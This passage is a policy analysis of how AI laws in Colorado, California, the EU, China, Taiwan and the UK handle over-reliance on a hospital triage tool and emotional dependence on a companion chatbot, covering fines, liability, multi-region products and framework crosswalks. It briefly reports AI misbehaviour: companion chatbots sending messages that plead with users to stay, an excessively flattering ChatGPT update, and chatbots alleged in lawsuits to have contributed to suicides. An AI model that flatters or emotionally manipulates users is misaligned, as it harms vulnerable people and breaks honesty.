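Colorado repealed its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before it took effect. Following NIST's framework is "no longer a codified legal defense" there, according to GLACIS (2026), a compliance company. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the repeal also removed the law's risk-management and impact-assessment duties. Firms in Colorado therefore have less reason to study how people use their systems.

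The replacement is the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), whose duties begin on 1 January 2027. It requires organisations to tell people when AI materially influences important decisions about them, such as hiring. After an unfavourable decision, they must explain the AI's role within 30 days and offer human review on request, where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence and must not "default to the system output".

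That is a clear rule against automation bias, but it applies only to reviews. An employer could post a notice and train a few people to handle appeals without changing how it makes its initial decisions. If it rejected 1,000 applicants and 20 asked for a review, 980 rejections would stand unreviewed. Hospitals have even less to do, because the law largely exempts organisations covered by the federal health-privacy law.

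Colorado's law also gives firms a reason to remove scores, rankings and recommendations from a tool's output, since it does not cover tools that only summarise information for a person. A recruiter could still rely too heavily on a summary that left out an applicant's best job.

California's rules give firms a reason to add a human reviewer. The rules, which also apply from 1 January 2027, cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They do not cover a system if a reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output and other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. But in the EU, adding the same reviewer would not change whether the system is high-risk.

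The Californian approach could reduce harm if reviewers do the job properly. Reviewing 1,000 applications takes 83 hours at five minutes each, but less than six hours at 20 seconds each. An employer has an obvious reason to choose the shorter review and claim that it meets the test.

### China's scope line and user thresholds

In China, a company can avoid the companion rules if its product does not involve sustained emotional interaction. It might remove named characters, make its chatbot more formal or have it forget earlier conversations. Calling the product a work assistant is not enough, because the rules, in Geopolitechs' translation, exclude work assistants only if they do not involve such interaction.

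Some of these changes are more likely to reduce dependence than others. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, making the chatbot's manner colder reduced attachment, while giving it access to earlier conversations mostly made no difference. A company that deleted the chatbot's memory but kept its warmth might strengthen its legal position without much helping the lonely man.

The user thresholds probably influence companies less than the scope line does. Launching a companion service triggers a security assessment whatever its size, so the thresholds give companies little reason to stay small. A company that split a service with 900,000 monthly users into ten apps with 90,000 each would keep every app below the threshold of 100,000, but it would need ten assessments at launch. A single app would need two, one at launch and one on passing the threshold.

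Companies also have a potentially more damaging incentive to detect fewer problems. Several duties begin only when a company discovers a problem, such as signs of over-dependence in a user, so a company with a poor detector has fewer warnings to send. The Measures' requirement that companies be able to warn users about over-dependence is meant to prevent this. But the Measures set no minimum accuracy for detection, so a company could install a weak detector and truthfully report that it had found few dependent users.

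### Waiting for Taiwan's ministries

*MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework* (Tseng and Cheng, 2026) confirms that Taiwan's framework does not currently bind private firms directly. A vendor therefore spends least by waiting for its ministry's rules.

A vendor still has reason to try to influence those rules. Adding a review step to the triage tool should not change its classification, but evidence that the step works could persuade the health ministry to choose lighter measures. This would reduce harm if vendors ran honest trials and published the results. But if officials relied on whatever vendors chose to submit, they would mostly see favourable results.

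### Fines and time to fix a violation

The EU threatens much larger fines than the other governments.

| Law | Largest fine | Chance to correct the problem first |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: banned manipulation | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover | No guaranteed period |
| EU AI Act: high-risk duties, once they apply | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover | No guaranteed period |
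| Texas | $200,000 per violation, or $40,000 a day if it continues | 60 days |
| Colorado | $20,000 per violation | 60 days where a cure is possible, until 2030; not guaranteed for knowing or repeated violations |
| China: companion services | 200,000 yuan | Usually, unless the case is serious |
| Taiwan: risk framework | None for firms | Not applicable |

The Colorado figure comes from Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026).

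For a company with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion, the largest EU fine would be €70 million, more than 2,000 times the largest in China. But the size of a fine matters only if a regulator can prove a violation. A regulator enforcing the EU's ban on manipulation has to show that significant harm is at least reasonably likely, while a Chinese regulator could act just because a chatbot obstructed a user who tried to leave.

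A correction period is fair to firms that make honest mistakes, but it also lets others put off complying until a regulator contacts them. The delay does little harm if the violation is a missing notice, which a company can add in a day. A correction period works less well for dependence, because changing a chatbot within 60 days does not restore friendships a user has already lost.

Colorado's attorney general has also promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adapt. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the promise is not binding and gives firms nothing concrete to plan around. The Chamber wants the duties to start at least 12 months after the rules are final. Its complaint about vagueness is reasonable, since a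 firm cannot tell whether careless human review would count as egregious.

### Who pays when the overseer errs

A fine does not compensate a patient who waits too long because a nurse accepted a wrong ranking. The patient may have to sue, and the hospital will usually pay for its employee's mistake. But the nurse could lose her job or licence, even if the hospital gave her only 20 seconds per patient.

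People who oversee machines have good reason to worry about being blamed when the machines fail. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly at fault because she had been watching her phone, but Uber had given one person the tedious job of monitoring a car that usually drove itself. If a company can expect its overseer to take most of the blame, it has less reason to make oversight workable.

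Colorado's new law divides responsibility by fault, though only in discrimination cases. Davis Wright Tremaine report that developers are generally not liable when a customer uses a system for something other than its intended or documented purpose. A developer therefore has a reason to write demanding instructions, such as telling recruiters to read every application in full, even if it knows few customers will do so. But the law voids contract terms that would make one party pay for the other's discrimination.

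A California law signed in October 2025 bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to DLA Piper (2025). Other defences remain, so a vendor could still argue, for example, that a nurse should have caught the AI's error.

A second Californian law, signed in September 2026, creates a voluntary system of independent AI auditors. An early draft, described by Pillsbury in 2025, offered certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. This gives developers a better incentive than a complete defence would, because those that pass an audit still have reason to fix problems the auditor missed.

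The EU's revised Product Liability Directive could help patients more. It covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and a maker's liability for a defective product is not reduced when someone else's mistake contributed to the injury. A triage company could not reduce what it owed a patient by blaming the nurse. The patient would still have to prove that the tool was defective, which is hard if it is right 95% of the time.

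### Engagement, lawsuits and reputation

A company that sells AI companions can lose far more by making its product less absorbing than by paying a small fine. Suppose it has a million customers paying $10 a month, and removing messages that plead with users to stay shortens the average subscription by two months. The company would lose $20 million, while China's largest fine is about $30,000. Only a threat to the service itself, large legal costs, or serious damage to its reputation would give the company a financial reason to remove the messages.

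Concern for its reputation can give a company a reason to make a chatbot less flattering, but also to keep one that users are attached to. In April 2025, after public criticism, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback from users. In August it removed GPT-4o, an older model that some users had grown attached to, but restored it for paying customers within days after they complained.

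Defenders of lighter regulation can point out that lawsuits already push companies towards caution. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of a mother's case against Character Technologies to proceed. The mother alleged that the company's chatbot had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. That August, the parents of Adam Raine, the teenager after whom California named Adam's Law, sued OpenAI. About a week later, OpenAI announced parental controls. In November, Character Technologies stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with several families, including the Florida mother.

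These changes came soon after the lawsuits, but politicians and regulators were also pressing the companies, so the lawsuits may not have been the only cause. The settlements also left unresolved what a court would have required. Still, a case that can reach a jury exposes a company to damages and bad publicity that could cost far more than most of the fines in the table.

Lawsuits push companies most strongly to prevent deaths, especially of children. Some of the seven cases filed against OpenAI in California in November 2025 concerned adults, but those cases alleged suicide or severe psychological harm. A man who gradually stopped seeing his friends while using a chatbot would find it much harder to prove how it harmed him. A company that mainly fears lawsuits can respond most cheaply by excluding minors and improving its handling of suicidal messages, and neither change would help him.

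Lawsuits can also discourage companies from studying dependence, because the results could become evidence against them. Texas partly addresses this by protecting companies that find their own violations. A similar protection for research on dependence would be more useful if it required companies to publish their results and act on them. Otherwise, a company could study its most dependent customers, change nothing and use the study as a defence.

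## Two products taken through five jurisdictions

A company that sells in several countries has to satisfy several of these laws at once. Suppose one firm sells the same triage tool to hospitals in the United States, the EU, China, Taiwan and the UK, and another sells the same companion chatbot to adults in all five. The chatbot uses text only and does not search the web.

Of the five jurisdictions, China regulates the chatbot most heavily, and the EU will regulate the triage tool most heavily from December 2027. Until then, the tool's main binding rules come from medical-device law, which all five jurisdictions had before they wrote their AI frameworks.

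### The triage tool

| Place | Binding rule | Who carries the duty | Must build | Must record | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Medical-device law, unless the tool is exempt decision support | Maker | Usually a product the regulator clears before sale | Complaints, malfunctions and injuries | In force |
| EU | Medical-device law, then also the AI Act | Maker; later also the hospital | Protection against errors in use; later, ways to understand, override and stop the tool | Technical file; later, an assessment of oversight and six months of logs | Device law: May 2021; AI Act: 2 December 2027 |
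| China | Medical-device law, if the tool analyses data from medical devices | Maker | A product the regulator registers before sale | Adverse events | In force |
| Taiwan | Medical-device law; AI rules from the health ministry may follow | Maker, for now | A product that meets device rules | Adverse events | Device law: May 2021; AI rules due by January 2028 |
| UK | Medical-device law; data protection; safety standards in the English NHS | Maker and hospital | A safe product; safeguards for patients if no person is meaningfully involved | Hazards and how each organisation controls them | In force; current data rules since 5 February 2026 |

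US rules are stricter than NIST's voluntary guidance suggests. US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation, but only if professionals can review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. In 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) excluded software for time-critical decisions from this exemption, partly because urgency makes automation bias worse. The FDA relaxed its guidance in January 2026, but the reliance condition still applies because it is in the statute. An emergency triage tool fits the exemption poorly, so its maker would probably need FDA clearance. However, the reliance condition concerns how the maker intends professionals to use the tool, so a tool that did qualify would not lose the exemption just because nurses at one hospital had stopped checking its recommendations.

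In the EU, device law already places software that informs diagnosis or treatment in a class that normally needs an outside body's approval. It also requires makers to reduce the risk of errors in use. The AI Act will add duties aimed more directly at over-reliance. The amended text in Osborne Clarke requires makers to estimate risks under foreseeable misuse and to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Makers must also assess in the technical file which oversight measures the system needs. A careful maker could therefore limit the share of planted errors that nurses accept in testing. But the Act lets makers choose the metrics, so a maker could set thresholds only for the tool's accuracy.

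Some of these duties may be reduced for systems that are high-risk through product law. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's requirements for these systems because product law already protects people equally well. The tool may keep the full duties even if other medical AI does not, because emergency triage is also on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses.

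Whether the tool counts as a medical device in China depends on what data it reads. Classification guidance from 2021 generally treats software as a medical device if it analyses data from medical devices. The tool could therefore fall under device law if it read data from a heart monitor, but might not if it used only patients' descriptions of their symptoms. Ethical review rules from March 2026 may also apply. They require expert review for certain high-risk AI activities that affect human behaviour, emotions or health, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

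The UK currently gives the hospital more responsibility than the EU does. NHS safety standards in England require both the maker and the hospital to keep a hazard log, which could include the risk of nurses confirming rankings without checking them. ICO's *Human review*, part of the data regulator's audit guidance, states that reviewers should have the knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge an AI decision. A hospital could formally meet both the standards and the guidance without measuring how many errors its nurses catch.

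### The companion chatbot

| Place | Binding rule | Who carries the duty | Must build | Must record | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Companion-chatbot laws in some states | Operator | AI disclosure and a crisis procedure; extra protections for minors in most of these states | In California, yearly counts of crisis referrals from July 2027 | New York: November 2025; California: January 2026 |
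| EU | AI Act's disclosure duty and manipulation bans; data protection | Provider | Notice that the user is dealing with AI | Nothing specific to dependence | Bans: February 2025; notice: 2 August 2026 |
| China | Measures on companion services | Provider; app stores check compliance | Easy exit, reminders, dependence warnings, crisis response and a minor mode | Network logs and a safety assessment covering users' ages and time spent | 15 July 2026 |
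| Taiwan | No AI-specific rule for companies | Nobody yet | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Ministries' rules due by January 2028 |
| UK | General data-protection and consumer law | Provider | Nothing specific to attachment | Nothing specific to dependence | Illegal-content duties planned for 2027 |

China's entry is the longest, even without the older rules that still apply. Latham & Watkins note that companion services must also verify users' real identities and meet filing requirements for their algorithms. Users must provide information such as their age and an emergency contact when they register, so the lonely adult in Shanghai might have to name his sister as a contact before his first conversation. He would have more privacy in London, where the same product could ask only for an email address, but nobody there would have a duty to notice if he stopped sleeping.

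Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, describes China's measures as among the first comprehensive national policies on companion chatbots. New York's rule on reminders is stricter, however. It requires operators to remind users, including adults, at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human, while China requires that kind of reminder only when a company finds signs of over-dependence.

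Taiwan and the UK leave the largest gaps, although British ministers have proposed filling part of the UK's. In *Taiwan's AI Risk Classification Framework*, Tseng lists self-discipline guidelines, licensing and new statutes among the tools a regulator could choose, so a company cannot yet tell what it will have to build.

### Whom each law reaches

A company's home country matters less than where its customers are. The AI Act covers providers that place a system on the EU market, wherever they are established. It also covers foreign providers and deployers if people use the system's output in the EU. A firm in India that ranked patients for a Belgian hospital could therefore be covered even if its software never left India.

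China's measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. An American company that offered its chatbot there through a local business would have to comply. Latham & Watkins thinks the measures probably do not apply to providers based abroad, because the text does not mention them. The measures would then not protect the few mainland users who access a foreign chatbot, but China's broader regulation on generative AI expressly covers foreign providers. A Chinese company would not have to change a product it offers only overseas to comply with the measures.

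California's law applies to any operator that makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state, so a company in Paris could owe a user in Fresno duties that it does not owe a user in Lyon. Medical-device laws similarly apply based on where the product is sold, and foreign makers generally need a local representative. Taiwan's framework does not apply directly to any company, foreign or domestic.

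### One product or several versions

A firm can build one product that meets the strictest rule on each point, or a separate version for each region. A single product works well when the rules can be combined. For example, a chatbot could use a pop-up every two hours to tell every user how long they have been talking and that they are talking to AI. This would meet both China's two-hour rule and New York's three-hour rule. Because every user would see the pop-up, the firm would also not have to settle whom China's rule covers. Latham & Watkins present the two-hour reminder as a duty towards users who show signs of dependence, but the wording can also be read to cover everyone.

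OpenAI has mostly followed this approach of offering one product everywhere. It added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025, before New York's law took effect. In January 2026 it began using a system that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. It released the system worldwide except in the EU, where it planned to follow some weeks later because of regional requirements.

Other rules are harder to combine. A companion built for China has to avoid political content that users elsewhere may want to discuss. It also has to respond to signs of dependence and extreme emotion. In Europe, a system that inferred a user's mental health from messages would probably be processing health data, which EU law allows only on narrow grounds. If it inferred emotions from the user's voice, it could also become high-risk under the AI Act. A firm that applied China's protections everywhere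 might therefore break European law or take on much heavier duties.

MiniMax, a Shanghai company, launched separate versions in 2023, Talkie for users overseas and Xingye for users in mainland China. This lets it apply Chinese content and identity rules to Xingye without imposing them on Talkie's users. MiniMax also need not extend the Chinese protections against dependence to Talkie.

Cost helps explain which of China's protections companies apply in other countries. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year outside China, and a separate Chinese version costs $2 million a year to maintain. The company saves money by splitting the product if applying China's rules everywhere would cost it more than $2 million a year, or 2% of its foreign revenue. An exit button that works promptly might cost less than that, but removing features that make customers stay would probably cost more.

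A regulator can act against an AI companion without a law on AI companions, as Italy's data-protection authority did with Replika, an app from the American company Luka. In February 2023 the authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million after finding, among other things, that Luka lacked a valid legal basis for processing the data and had no age checks. Data-protection law gave the authority power over a foreign company years before the AI Act's disclosure duty applied. But the case was about whether Luka could lawfully use people's data, and a company could comply without making its chatbot any less absorbing.

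Around the time of the order, Luka also removed erotic roleplay for users in every country, and many were distressed. It is unclear how much the Italian order influenced the removal. In March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February. The users' distress suggests that a firm adopting a strict rule worldwide should consider introducing it gradually.

The triage tool's maker has less choice, because hospitals sort patients by different scales. Many American hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, many British ones use the Manchester Triage System, and Taiwan has its own national scale. The maker could use the same model and override button everywhere, but the categories on the screen would differ. Evidence that nurses in Manchester catch the tool's errors would therefore be only a rough guide to whether nurses in Taipei would catch them.

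### What an ISO certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, is the best-known attempt to give firms one system for many markets. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* lists impact assessment, staff competence, internal audit and corrective action among the standard's contents. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets the requirements.

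Certification would help both firms. The triage company would need clear responsibilities and records in every market, and a hospital could ask for the certificate before buying. But the certificate covers the organisation's processes and gives little information about what happens when people use its product. A chatbot company could assess emotional dependence, judge it a minor risk, document that decision and still be certified. The certificate also doesn't replace compliance with the AI Act, for which European standards bodies have been drafting a separate quality-management standard, prEN 18286.

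### Where the two harms drop out

Official tables that NIST calls crosswalks match entries in one framework with entries in another. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* describes the first table between NIST and Singapore, from 2023, as a guide to how adopting one framework can help meet the other's criteria. These tables save work when both frameworks cover the same subject, but they are harder to apply to over-reliance and emotional dependence because NIST says little about either.

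NIST publishes a table, supplied by Microsoft, that matches its 2023 framework to a final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The table pairs GOVERN 3.2, the entry on human-AI configurations and oversight, with general headings such as "Competence" and "Human resources". One of the six pairings appears to contain a mistake, since it gives the number for AI roles and responsibilities but the title "Management review inputs". The table matches the entry on human oversight to headings about design processes and documentation. A company could follow all these headings without considering whether people accept wrong output.

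More meaning is lost when one table is used after another. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) matches ISO's controls to AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework. It places the control on human resources in a group matched to "Organisational Considerations". Someone who followed the tables from NIST's entry on human-AI configuration could therefore end up checking whether the company had enough staff.

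A newer and much more detailed table, from NIST (2025), matches the individual actions in AI 600-1 to checks in AI Verify. The *AI Verify Testing Framework*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), contains the full checks, so readers can see how much of them the table keeps.

| NIST's suggested action | Matching check in AI Verify | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Record when people override the AI (MS-4.2-004) | Monitor and evaluate overrides (10.3.2) | All of the monitoring, without NIST's focus on where content came from |
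| Track outcomes of human-AI configurations (MP-3.4-005) | Review the model after release (4.4.1) | General risk monitoring; nothing on how people and AI perform together |
| Document human-like features (MS-2.5-004) | Track anthropomorphising (6.7.2) | The instruction, but none of the listed evidence concerns it |
| Consider aversion and emotional entanglement when ranking risks (GV-1.3-001) | Assess the importance and risks of each use (4.2.1 and 4.3.1) | Neither harm by name |

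The match on overrides is an improvement because it removes an odd restriction in NIST's version. Overrides are also the subject of the only NIST action that the table places under "Human agency & oversight". AI Verify's most useful check for over-reliance, 3.4.1, is outside that heading. It covers logs of whether a person accepted or rejected each AI recommendation, which a hospital could compare with patients' later outcomes. The table doesn't include this check, so a company that relied on the table alone would miss it.

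AI Verify addresses emotional dependence less well. To meet check 1.1.3, a company needs evidence that users understand there is no human behind the content "with whom they might form a relationship". IMDA suggests gathering this evidence through interviews, questionnaires or observation, which is more demanding than posting a notice. But a companion product would pass if its users knew it was software, however attached to it they were. AI Verify does use the word "overreliance", but to mean a company's dependence on outside suppliers.

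The table can also hide matters that the other framework handles better. Check 11.2.1 covers AI's effects on people's skills and their capacity to learn and make decisions, which would include deskilling. The table links only one NIST action to this check, and that action is about identifying groups a system might affect.

NIST's *Crosswalk 2* compares its 2023 framework with Japan's guidelines by topic. It has no topic for over-reliance or emotional dependence, because the topics come from NIST's Playbook. Under both human oversight and human-AI teaming, it reports "No differences noted". Yet the teaming entry cites the human-centred principle in which Japan asks businesses to guard against excessive dependence and the manipulation of emotions. According to a footnote, the phrase refers only to major conceptual differences and does not rule out others. A compliance officer could miss the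 footnote and conclude that following NIST's framework was enough to meet Japan's guidelines.

ISO/IEC 42005 is a standard on assessing AI's impact, which makes it a natural place to consider both harms. NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005* is too broad to show whether the standard includes either one, because it matches whole categories to clauses with titles such as "Allocating responsibilities".

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* warns that listing a table comparing two frameworks does not imply that either fully covers the other. The list would be little help to the two firms because it has no table for China, Taiwan or the UK, and its only comparison with the AI Act dates from January 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. A more useful table would start with a specific harm, such as nurses accepting wrong rankings, and leave a blank wherever a framework has no rule for it.
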